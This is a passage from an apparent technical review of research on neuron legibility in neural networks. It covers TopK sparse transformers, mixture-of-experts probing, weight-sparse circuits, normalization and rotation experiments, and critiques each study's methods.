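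| The neuron fires for | Prediction when on | Prediction when off | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | A's token for certain | The other three, 1/3 each | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 |
| A and B | Their two tokens, 1/2 each | The other two, 1/2 each | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

The mixed neuron gives the lower loss. A is harder to predict than before, but B, C and D are all easier.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes can't produce fully monosemantic language models. Their argument covers only models trained on next-token prediction, so it doesn't conflict with the monosemantic solutions that Jermyn and colleagues found in toy networks.

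Mixing helps in this example because there are too few neurons. With three neurons, one each for A, B and C, the model can infer D when none of them fires, and the loss falls to zero. Real text has far more than four features, so any layer will probably still have too few neurons, but the example suggests that sparse firing should work better in a much wider layer.

### A wide layer with a strict limit

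Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, combined extra width with a limit on how many neurons can fire. Their models have five layers and a residual stream of 256 numbers, and they learned from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer applies ReLU and then TopK:

MLP(x) = D TopK(ReLU(Ux))

The layer has 256 × M neurons, where M is a width multiplier. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models, one for each combination of seven widths (M from 1 to 64) and five limits (K of 8, 16, 32 or 64, or no limit). They trained each model on the same 4.9 billion tokens in the same order. Every 1,000 steps, they restarted any neuron that fired on fewer than about five tokens in a million, so that it could learn something useful.

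The final loss L roughly followed a simple formula:

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

The formula explains 94% of the variation among the models. Tightening the limit from 64 neurons to 8 raises the predicted loss by about 3%, and making the layer about 2.3 times as wide offsets the increase. However, very wide, very sparse layers can have many dead neurons, which fire on less than one token in a million. At M = 64 and K = 8, 22.9% of the neurons were dead, so the researchers concentrated on the model with M = 32 and K = 8, in which 3.5% were dead. This model has 8,192 neurons per layer, and at most eight fire on any token, so the average activation density is about 0.1%.

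To score the neurons, they sampled 100 from each model. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from its top activating examples, then used only that description to predict whether the neuron fired on each of 20 new examples. The neuron was active on ten of these, chosen with a preference for strong activations, and silent on the other ten. The score is the average accuracy of the predictions.

| Model | Score | 95% confidence interval |
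|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 0.500 | – |
| Dense, M = 1 | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| Dense, M = 4 (same loss as the sparse model) | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Dense, M = 32 (same width as the sparse model) | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Sparse, M = 32 and K = 8 | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

A dense model here has ReLU neurons with no limit on how many fire. Width alone seems to help a little, as it did in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, but the TopK limit helps much more. The gap is too wide for sampling error to explain.

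### Does the score favor neurons that rarely fire?

The comparison could exaggerate the benefit of TopK if the scoring method inflates the scores of neurons that rarely fire. The balanced test removes their most obvious advantage. In ordinary text, a description that matches nothing would be right about almost every token for such a neuron, but on the balanced test it scores only 50%.

Rare neurons still have a less obvious advantage, because their silent examples are easier. Suppose a neuron fires on 0.03% of tokens, and its description covers all of those plus an equal number on which the neuron is silent. The description is wrong half the time it predicts firing. But if the ten silent examples are random tokens, the chance of including one that the description gets wrong is only about 0.3%, so the score is almost always perfect. If a neuron fires on 20% of tokens and its description has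 the same flaw, the extra 20% make up a quarter of the silent tokens, so the average score is 0.875. The two descriptions have the same precision and recall, yet the rarer neuron scores higher.

This bias can explain only part of the difference, because the score also depends on identifying the active examples. If a rare neuron fires equally often for two unrelated things and the description mentions only one, predictions based on it will be correct for half of the active examples and all of the inactive ones, for a score of 0.75. The sparse model's average of 0.866 is well above that. But a description that names both things would score 1, so a high score shows that a neuron is predictable but not necessarily monosemantic.

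The test would be harder if the examples where a neuron doesn't fire resembled those where it does. For a neuron that responds to "lesson" in "learned a lesson", the examples where it doesn't fire could include "piano lesson". Comparing neurons from sparse and dense models that fire equally often would also separate the benefit of rare firing from any other effect of TopK.

Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 random neurons from the sparse model at several levels of activation and judged that each one responds to a specific concept. That judgment holds up well for some neurons, such as one in the third layer that fires on 0.03% of tokens, most strongly on "lesson" at the end of a story. At about a tenth of its peak, it still fires in closely related phrases such as "learned that". But a neuron in the fourth layer fires on 0.45% of tokens, most strongly on the colon or dash before a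 surprising object appears ("something they had never seen before:"). At half of its peak, it fires on words like "a" and "day", and at a tenth, on "it" and "that" in sentences that introduce nothing surprising. Its description fits the strongest activations much better than the rest, so TopK doesn't remove the problem that Elhage and colleagues found with SoLU.

OpenAI also compared activation functions in its 2023 work on using GPT-4 to explain neurons. One of the researchers suggested a sparse activation function, and OpenAI reports that training models with different functions improved the explanation scores. Those scores are correlations rather than accuracies on a balanced test, so the improvement appears under two scoring methods. Both methods still rely on descriptions written from the examples that activate a neuron most strongly.

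#### Tracing a prediction

Causal tests avoid some of these difficulties because they measure how neurons affect the output. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the sparse model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues searched for a small set of neurons that could still produce this prediction when all other neurons were set to zero. Eleven neurons preserved about 95% of the probability. Removing only those eleven cut it to a fifth, whereas removing eleven random neurons changed almost nothing.

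The eleven neurons also made sense together. Some responded to particular words in the prompt, one responded to hunger, and later ones promoted verbs and "eat" itself. When the researchers set the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely. They repeated the search on 15 other prompts. Across all the prompts where the search succeeded, it needed a median of 12 neurons, and it failed to reach 95% within 50 neurons on only one prompt.

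Part of this compactness follows from the design. With eight active neurons in each of five layers, a ten-word prompt involves only about 400 neuron activations, far fewer than a dense model of the same width would normally use. A small set of neurons can also be enough to produce a prediction without being necessary for it. Three neurons reproduced the prediction "mirror" in a prompt about someone brushing her hair, but the word kept 90% of its probability when they were removed, so other neurons must support the same answer.

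### Turning sparse neurons back into dense ones

Korznikov and colleagues used their sparse model, whose neurons were mostly legible, to observe how polysemantic neurons form. They trained a smaller, dense layer to copy the output of the model's third layer. The dense layer had 1,024 neurons instead of 8,192 and no limit on how many could fire. It copied the output fairly well, with an error equal to 7.8% of the output's natural variation.

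They then measured how strongly each dense neuron fired, on average, when a given sparse neuron was active. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the response to a typical sparse neuron, while 80% of a typical dense neuron's activity was associated with about 150 sparse neurons. The two figures are consistent, since there are eight sparse neurons for each dense one and 20 × 8 is 160.

One dense neuron shows what the mixing looks like. Four sparse neurons contributed most to it:

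| The sparse neuron fires on | It promotes |
|---|---|
| "own" | Parts of the body |
| "they" | Verbs |
| "together" | "again" and "in" |
| "upon" | Expressions of time |

The mixing also appears in the weights. The researchers averaged the weights of the sparse neurons associated with each dense neuron, counting stronger associations more, and compared this average with the dense neuron's weights. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, was typically around 0.60, compared with about 0.15 when they shuffled the associations.

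The figure of 150 probably overstates how many separate features a dense neuron represents, because the method counts sparse neurons that are merely active at the same time. Suppose two sparse neurons always fire together and the dense layer has a separate neuron for each. Each dense neuron will then seem to be associated with both sparse neurons, even though it represents only one. With eight sparse neurons active on a typical token, such coincidences must be common.

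The same problem affects the finding that sparse neurons that often fire together had more similar patterns of dense activity than those that rarely do. Two neurons that fire on the same tokens will have similar average patterns however the dense layer stores them, so the similarity may not reflect how they are stored. Switching on one sparse neuron at a time would show whether it does. If so, the result would resemble the clustering of related words that Prieto and colleagues found and contrast with *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which features that occur together stayed apart.

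The experiment shows that a layer with fewer neurons can reproduce most of what a wide layer of legible neurons computes, and that the smaller layer's neurons mix many of the original ones. We can only guess that such a wide, sparse layer would be a good description of what the dense layer in a normal language model does.

#### Searching for known neurons

Researchers who study dense models often try to recover features after training. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input. The Sparse Transformer allows a direct test of both, because its output is a sum of at most eight known directions, one for each active neuron.

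Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and an SAE with 8,192 directions each and let them use eight at a time, as in the layer they were studying. They then matched each neuron's output direction with the closest direction that each method had learned. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE.

The SAE seems to have had the easier task, since it is given the output it has to reconstruct, and it could have learned the layer's own directions. It reconstructed the output with an error of only 3.8% but still found different directions. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the units a model uses. When neurons are already legible, researchers can read them directly and avoid this uncertainty.

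### Do legible neurons make a model worse?

At a fixed size, limiting how neurons share features makes a model perform worse. Using SoLU without the LayerNorm hurt performance as much as making the model 30–50% smaller. The main Sparse Transformer needed eight times as many neurons in its MLP layers to match the loss of a dense model. Its down projection handles only eight active neurons per token, but the layer still has to calculate all 8,192 sums to find the largest ones. Its MLP layers therefore need about four times as many multiplications as those of the dense model. Making connections sparse also involves a trade-off. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size makes it less capable but easier to interpret, while larger models can be both more capable and easier to interpret.

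Some researchers make the stronger claim that monosemantic neurons hold a model back and that training should discourage them. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) traces this idea to Wang and colleagues (2024), who relied on evidence that larger models are less monosemantic. Advocates have since extended the idea to large-scale pretraining. Yan and colleagues argue that training should encourage monosemanticity instead.

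They begin by showing that the evidence from model size is inconsistent. It comes from a proxy that multiplies a neuron's bias by the length of its input weights. In an idealized case with n mutually exclusive features spaced evenly around a circle, the product should be:

cos(2π/n) / (cos(2π/n) − 1)

This gives 0 for four features, −1 for six and about −2.4 for eight, so a lower value suggests that more features share the space. By this measure, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model is more monosemantic than the 6.9-billion one, but the 1.4-billion model is more monosemantic than the 1-billion one. The two largest GPT-2 models score higher than the medium-sized one.

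The proxy may not work outside the idealized case. In the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, the monosemantic neurons were the ones with negative biases, so the proxy would have ranked the neurons in reverse order. Even with a perfect measure, a trend across models of different sizes wouldn't show that legible neurons cause poor performance, because the models also differ in other ways.

Yan and colleagues then tested their own view by fine-tuning Llama models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They added a penalty that makes a layer's activations less correlated, which they treat as a proxy for monosemanticity. GPT-3.5 judged whether the models' answers met the criteria for each dataset. On a dataset about avoiding toxic text, the share of acceptable answers was:

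| Model | DPO | DPO with an L1 penalty | DPO with the decorrelation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44% | 50% | 56% |
| Llama-2-7B Chat | 30% | 28% | 43% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 56% | 58% | 57% |

The decorrelation penalty also beat plain DPO on two other datasets, one about reframing negative thoughts and one about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). These results support the penalty as a fine-tuning method, but they provide little evidence about neurons. Yan and colleagues measure decorrelation by comparing the activation vectors of different inputs, and rotating the neuron axes doesn't change these comparisons. A rotation can mix every neuron, as in the earlier 45-degree example, so the measure can't distinguish monosemantic neurons from thoroughly mixed ones. Yan and colleagues suggest that the penalty works by reducing overfitting, which doesn't require legible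 neurons. They also measured the list Ux before the gate multiplies it, whereas a "neuron" in a gated layer usually means the product.

Neither side of this dispute has varied the legibility of neurons while holding the rest of the model fixed. The SoLU comparison comes closer, and its models with more legible strong activations performed as well as the others. Monosemanticity could still reduce performance, though, because the LayerNorm allowed the remaining features in those models to stay mixed.

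Yan and colleagues also replaced SiLU with ReLU in a trained Llama model before fine-tuning it, and the model collapsed. They attribute this to having far less data for fine-tuning than for pretraining. Anyone who wants the legibility of a sparser activation function will therefore probably have to choose it before pretraining or retrain the model for a long time afterwards.

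## Language models with sparse experts or sparse weights

A TopK layer computes all of its neurons and then sets most of them to zero. Models can also be sparse in other ways. A mixture-of-experts model runs only a small part of each MLP layer on a given token, and a weight-sparse model has very few connections between its neurons and the residual stream.

### How routing could keep features apart

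In a mixture-of-experts model (MoE), a set of smaller MLPs, called experts, takes the place of each MLP layer. A router gives every expert a score for the current token, and only the experts with the highest scores run. The output is a weighted sum:

MoE(x) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives it, which is zero for experts that don't run. The open model OLMoE-1B-7B has 64 experts in each layer and runs eight of them on each token, so each expert processes one token in eight on average, and its neurons aren't computed on the others.

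Developers mainly use mixture-of-experts (MoE) models because they are efficient, but the design could also make neurons more legible. An MoE can have many more neurons than a dense model that does the same amount of computation per token, which reduces the need for features to share neurons. The router can also keep unrelated features apart. If Korean text and chess notation always go to different experts, no expert neuron can respond to both. An expert that receives both is as likely to represent them with shared neurons as a small dense layer would be.

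#### Experts in toy networks

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested the idea by replacing the reconstruction model from *Toy Models of Superposition* with a router and several smaller models, the experts. The compressed dimensions again have no activation function. The paper uses "more monosemantic" to mean less superposition, not features that line up with neurons.

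Given 20 features, a dense network with six dimensions represented ten, and an MoE with three two-dimensional experts represented eight. Any two features in the dense network could interfere, but in the MoE only features in the same expert could.

Chaudhari and colleagues then divided 20 dimensions among more and more experts, with 100 equally important features. The dense network represented the most features per dimension, and this number fell as the number of experts rose. The dense network also had the lowest loss, by about 0.03 to 0.08, although the gap narrowed with more experts. The MoEs therefore avoided superposition partly by representing fewer features.

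This experiment gives little evidence about sparser routing, because the share of experts that ran stayed between a fifth and a quarter. The measure is also hard to compare across the networks, because it averages the features per dimension over the experts, using router weights that add up to 1, and then divides by the number of experts that run. If we apply the formula as written, a network whose experts all hold 1.5 features per dimension scores 1.5 when one expert runs and 0.3 when five do. The three MoEs ran one, two and five experts, and their scores decreased in that order.

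Dense toy networks can switch abruptly between ignoring a feature and representing it. Chaudhari and colleagues also looked for these switches in models that had two or three features and ran one expert at a time. Adding experts replaced the sharp boundaries with gradual changes, and one expert tended to specialize in the most important feature. But each new expert also added dimensions. Two one-dimensional experts have room for two features, so the capacity theory would predict less sharing even if routing had no special effect.

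### Probing the experts of real models

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared six MoE language models with six dense ones. They probed for 58 concepts, such as numerals, LaTeX subscripts and Python comments, using k-sparse probes, which predict a concept from at most k neurons. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them positive examples. They trained a probe on every layer of the dense models and every expert of the MoEs, tested it on a quarter of the data and kept the best result for each model.

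The best experts often had near-perfect F1 scores with a single neuron. Dense models scored lower, and the gap was largest at k = 1. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its roughly 7 billion parameters per token, also beat OLMo-7B, a dense model with about the same total number of parameters. Herbst and colleagues concluded that sparse routing, not the number of parameters, was the main reason for the cleaner neurons. They also found that MoEs that run a smaller share of their experts tended to score higher. Mixtral-8x7B, which runs a quarter of its experts, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a sixteenth.

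The design of the test could produce part of both results.

#### A wider search on less data

OLMo-7B has 32 layers to choose from, while OLMoE has 16 × 64 = 1,024 experts. Each expert's probe also has less data, because Herbst and colleagues kept only the tokens that the router sent to that expert. Small test sets give noisy scores, and the best of many noisy scores is usually too high.

To see how large this effect could be, suppose every single-neuron probe in every model is correct 80% of the time, the probes' errors are independent, and the router spreads tokens evenly. Suppose also that the same test tokens are used both to pick the best probe and to score it. (The paper describes a training set and a test set, but no third set for picking the probe.) The last column shows the best score we should then expect.

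| Model | Experts that run | Layers or experts searched | Test tokens for each | Expected best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 32 | 1,250 | 82% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 256 | 312 | 86% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 1,024 | 156 | 90% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6,144 | 78 | 95% |

Although all of these probes are equally good, the MoEs appear to beat the dense model, and those with sparser routing appear to do best. The effect of luck is probably smaller in practice, because probes for the same concept tend to make the same mistakes. It would also shrink as k grows, since a probe that is already almost perfect has little room for lucky gains. So a gap that is largest at k = 1 could still be due to luck.

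#### Narrower inputs

The probes for experts also have an easier task, because each expert receives only some of the tokens. A neuron that fires on both numerals and proper nouns would be a poor detector of numerals in a dense model, but it would look perfect in an expert that receives numerals and verbs and no proper nouns. Calling it a numeral detector is fair, since it never runs on proper nouns in the model, but a dense neuron might look just as clean if it were tested on the same tokens.

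The score also leaves out positive examples routed to other experts. If an expert receives only 300 of the 2,500 numerals in the data, one of its neurons can score perfectly on those 300. Detecting the rest could take neurons in several other experts, so success at k = 1 doesn't show that one neuron represents the concept for the whole model.

Filtering can also upset the balance between positive and negative examples. A probe that labels every token positive has an F1 score of 0.67 on balanced data. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are positive, the same probe scores 0.95. Unless Herbst and colleagues rebalanced the data after filtering, their search would favor experts to which the router sends mostly positive tokens.

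A fairer test would narrow the dense model's inputs in the same way. Researchers could group tokens by the OLMoE expert that receives them, probe OLMo-7B on each group, search as many combinations of group and layer as there are experts, and score the best combination on new data. Any remaining gap could still have causes other than routing, such as the number of neurons. OLMoE has about 1.05 million expert neurons and OLMo-7B has about 352,000, even though their total sizes are similar.

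#### Describing whole experts

Herbst and colleagues suggest treating a whole expert as the unit to interpret. For each expert, they gave a language model 20 excerpts in which that expert added the most to the residual stream and had it write a one-sentence label. They then tested whether the label distinguished other strong examples from text that activated other experts. Most experts scored above 0.8. One OLMoE expert seems to close brackets in LaTeX.

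Like most descriptions of neurons, these labels are based on the strongest examples, in this case each expert's top 40 excerpts from a sample of 2 million tokens. An average OLMoE expert would process 250,000 of those tokens.

The labels help predict routing. When Herbst and colleagues wrote prompts to match an expert's label, the router consistently chose that expert. On prompts written for other experts, it left the expert out 80% of the time. The expert was also usually among the top eight contributors in its layer to the word it was supposed to promote, but only eight experts run, so this shows little more than that the router chose it. Some experts ranked first, which is better evidence that they promote the word.

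### Do neurons in experts stay polysemantic?

Korznikov and colleagues take the opposite view in discussing earlier work. They write that the units an MoE activates "remain polysemantic", and cite *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2025). That paper measures how much the tokens sent to different experts overlap and how decisively the router chooses between experts, but it doesn't test neurons.

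Its results do raise doubts about how well routers separate features. Developers usually add a term to the loss that makes the router use all experts about equally, so that none goes unused. Guo, Lu and colleagues argue that this also sends tokens to poorly suited experts, which makes the experts more alike and the router's scores for them more similar. During fine-tuning, they added one term that pushes the outputs of experts chosen for the same token toward right angles and another that rewards more varied routing scores. Across three MoEs, these terms reduced the overlap between experts by up to 45%.

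Overlap between experts doesn't determine whether their neurons are polysemantic. Two experts could process the same tokens and have only monosemantic neurons, or process completely different tokens and have only polysemantic ones. It is plausible that expert neurons remain polysemantic, but this citation doesn't establish it.

Some researchers have designed MoEs specifically for legibility. Chaudhari and colleagues describe one, MoE-X by Yang and colleagues, which has wide experts with ReLU neurons and a router that accounts for the sparsity of activations. The router can favor experts in which few neurons fire. Because MoE-X combines these changes, comparing it with an ordinary model can't isolate the effect of the routing.

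### Removing most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited how many connections a model has instead of how many of its neurons run. In an ordinary model, a neuron reads from and writes to every coordinate (which they call a channel) of the residual stream. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

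When weights are sparse, spreading a feature out uses more of the limited supply of nonzero weights. A neuron needs 500 weights to read all of a feature stored across 500 channels, but only one if the feature has its own channel. Using several neurons for one feature also takes more weights, because each neuron needs its own input and output weights. Sparse weights also give the residual stream a privileged basis, since rotating its axes would make most of the zero weights nonzero. But they don't guarantee that a neuron is monosemantic, because a neuron with only four input weights can still read four unrelated channels.

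Gao and colleagues trained the models, typically with eight layers and 2,048 channels, on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer over the first half of training, but left each neuron at least four so that fewer neurons would die. The models also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point in a layer. This helped up to a point, but making activations much sparser worsened the trade-off between performance and interpretability. The results therefore reflect both sparse weights and sparse activations.

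#### Smaller circuits

Gao and colleagues mainly measured the size of circuits, the parts of a model that can perform a task alone. They wrote 20 tasks that each require choosing between two next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could still perform it with everything else fixed at its average value. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with similar overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

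The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer is positive for both kinds of opening mark, so it detects that a string has begun. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The second neuron is easy to describe even though it stores two opposite cases in one number, as in the earlier example of two rare features.

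Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues inferred that a long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full sparse model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an unexpected error is much stronger evidence for a description than fitting the examples used to write it.

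Gao and colleagues chose three tasks to examine closely because their circuits looked simple. Some, but not all, of the neurons and channels in the quotation-mark circuit had exactly one meaning across all the training text. In circuits for harder tasks, many concepts were still spread over several units that also did other things, though less than in dense models.

#### The cost

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because graphics processors multiply matrices fastest in regular blocks, and scattered nonzero weights don't fit that pattern. Gao and colleagues estimate that an H100 processor can do about 16 times as much arithmetic with its dedicated matrix units as with all its other units. They expect that weight-sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones.

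The gains from larger sparse models mentioned earlier came from adding channels without adding nonzero weights, which gave the model more freedom in where to place its connections. But Gao and colleagues couldn't preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Longer training lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

### Connecting sparse models to dense ones

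Since the largest models will probably remain dense, Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model to correspond to the dense one layer by layer, with a "bridge" before each attention and MLP layer that translates dense activations into sparse ones and back. During training, some forward passes began in one model and finished in the other, and the sparse model and bridges were trained to make these mixed passes match the dense model's predictions.

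The researchers then changed a single channel in the sparse model and used a bridge to translate the change to the dense model. Changing the channel that records the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. Changing a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

These tests show that researchers can use the sparse model to find directions that influence the dense model. They don't show that the dense model computes its answer through the same steps as the sparse model, and the dense model's neurons are no more legible than before. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary and suggest training bridges for narrow but important behavior, such as deception, instead of trying to explain a whole model.

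#### When a circuit misrepresents the model

*weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested the circuit search on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks, but their advantage was weaker and less consistent on a third. The search could also find circuits for things the model doesn't do. In a nonsense task where the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, a circuit of about 30 units reached over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten units for choosing "he" or "she".

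Some units also changed their meaning when the rest of the model was missing. One seemed to classify sentences as questions in the isolated circuit, but its value in the full model didn't predict whether a sentence was a question. Normalization contributed to the problem. Removing most of the model shrank the residual stream, so the final normalization step magnified the weak signal that remained. When the researcher fixed the scaling at its original values, the search needed much larger circuits.

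The replication set the removed units to zero instead of their averages. This usually gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The replication's criticism is of the search, not of sparse training. A label that fits a neuron in an isolated circuit may not fit it in the complete model, so it is worth checking the description there.

### Reading single weights and neurons

Instead of looking for circuits, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to describe when each nonzero weight in an MLP layer matters. They set one weight to zero, recorded where in the text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short programs that might identify those places.

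They scored each program by restoring the weight only on the tokens where the program predicted it mattered. Suppose the loss is normally 2.0000 and rises to 2.0010 without the weight. If restoring the weight on the predicted tokens lowers the loss to 2.0002, that recovers 80% of the effect. A weight passed if restoring it on the predicted tokens recovered at least 75% of the effect, restoring it on all other tokens recovered at most 25%, and the program selected no more than half of all tokens.

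| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same architecture, so they give the fairest comparison. The sparse model's pass rate is less than twice the dense model's on the original text but more than six times as high on the strictest test, which suggests that many of the dense model's descriptions fitted chance patterns in the text. Even so, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in every model failed the strictest test, and a program that selects almost half of all tokens is hardly a precise description.

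Individual weights also matter more in sparse models, which makes their effects easier to measure. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed the strictest test, while the dense models had very few weights with such large effects. The larger effects probably explain some of the difference in overall pass rates, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that the sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size.

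A neuron can be illegible even if each of its weights is legible. For example, one input weight might matter only after quotation marks and another only inside lists. Each weight would be easy to describe, but the neuron would respond in both contexts.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents a system that proposes several descriptions of a unit, then writes 12 examples that should activate it and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. The system revises descriptions that fail, and if two quite different descriptions do equally well, it labels the unit polysemantic. The paper reports that this produces better descriptions than a single attempt does, both for sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2 models and for MLP neurons in weight-sparse transformers.

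In their main results, a revised description ranked first for 64% to 83% of the Gemma features, depending on which language model wrote the descriptions. These figures are less impressive than they look, because each original description competed with up to four revisions. If all five were equally good, a revision would still rank first 80% of the time. The comparison is also between descriptions of the same unit, so even a clear improvement wouldn't show whether sparse weights had made the neurons more legible.

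## Normalization, the optimizer and which axes carry meaning

Sparse weights single out the axes of the residual stream, but ordinary models have almost no zero weights. If their axes carry meaning, something else must favor those axes. The activation function does this for MLP neurons. Normalization might also favor certain axes, and so might the optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes.

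Suppose a layer has 256 neurons that each respond to a single feature. A random rotation replaces every neuron with a weighted sum of all 256. The squared weights add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16 in size, and each new neuron responds slightly to every feature. As in the earlier 45-degree example, the layer still represents the same features, and the next layer's weights can undo the rotation. Two networks can therefore give identical outputs even if only one of them has neurons that each respond to a single feature.

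### Which normalizations treat all directions alike

In the formulas below, xᵢ is coordinate i of a vector, and γᵢ and βᵢ are the gain and shift the network learns for that coordinate. Batch normalization is common in image networks, while language models use LayerNorm or RMSNorm.

BatchNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ (xᵢ − mᵢ)/sᵢ + βᵢ

LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ (xᵢ − μ)/σ + βᵢ

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ xᵢ / rms(x)

Here mᵢ and sᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate i across a batch of training inputs. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of the single vector x, and rms(x) is the square root of the average squared entry of x.

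A normalization treats all directions alike if rotating the vector first and rotating it back afterwards makes no difference. Without the gain and shift, the three compare as follows:

| Normalization | What it averages over | Directions it treats differently |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | Inputs, one coordinate at a time | Every axis |
| LayerNorm | The coordinates of one vector | Only (1, 1, …, 1), which it removes |
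| RMSNorm | The coordinates of one vector | None |

The direction that LayerNorm removes makes the same angle with every axis, so no coordinate gets special treatment.

A separate gain for each coordinate breaks the rotational symmetry. With gains of 2 and 1, RMSNorm turns the vector (1, 1) into (2, 1). If we first rotate (1, 1) by 45 degrees onto the first axis, normalize it and rotate it back, we get (2, 2).

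In a trained model, however, we can fold the gain into the next layer's weights without changing the output, as Heimersheim (2024) notes in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*. The gain can still matter during training, because the optimizer adjusts a separate number for each axis.

### Matching units to labelled concepts

The best evidence that a rotation destroys legibility comes from image networks. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled images in which people had marked where 1,197 concepts appear, including colors, textures, materials, objects and scenes. They then compared these markings with the activations of each unit (channel).

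For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all image locations, and took the locations above that level as the unit's active region. For each concept, they divided the area shared by the active region and the region labeled with that concept by the total area the two cover together. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio was above 0.04. To score a layer, they counted how many different concepts had at least one detector.

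This measures legibility, but leniently. If a unit's region and a concept's region are equally large, an overlap of about 8% of each is enough to pass. The method also looks only at strong activations and keeps only the best label, so a unit that detects both dogs and violins can pass as a dog detector. Human raters accepted 71% of the labels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, compared with 91% of labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted only 37%. (These figures cover only units that people had found interpretable.)

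#### Rotating the units

Earlier researchers had reported that random combinations of units were as meaningful as the units themselves. Bau and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating the 256 units in that last layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew with the size of the rotation.

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the work, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, and detectors disappeared in both. They also retrained the layers above the rotated units from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining without a rotation.

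Rotation did much more damage in Godfrey and colleagues' experiment than in Zhou and colleagues', probably because Godfrey and colleagues applied it just before an activation function. Zhou and colleagues applied it after an activation function and just before a matrix multiplication, whose weights can learn to undo the rotation.

#### The effect of batch normalization

Bau and colleagues also trained an AlexNet with batch normalization. It was slightly more accurate than the original (50.5% against about 50.0%) but had far fewer concept detectors. Three retrained copies of the original had similar numbers of detectors, so ordinary variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the drop.

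They conjecture that batch normalization "whitens" the activations, which would let the network drift into rotated axes during training. Whitened activations have equal variance and no correlations, so their variance is the same in every direction. But batch normalization only equalizes the variances of individual neurons. If two neurons have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, rotating them by 45 degrees gives variances of 1.5 and 0.5, which batch normalization would then equalize. AlexNet's ReLUs also favor the original axes, with or without normalization. Nobody measured whether the features had rotated.

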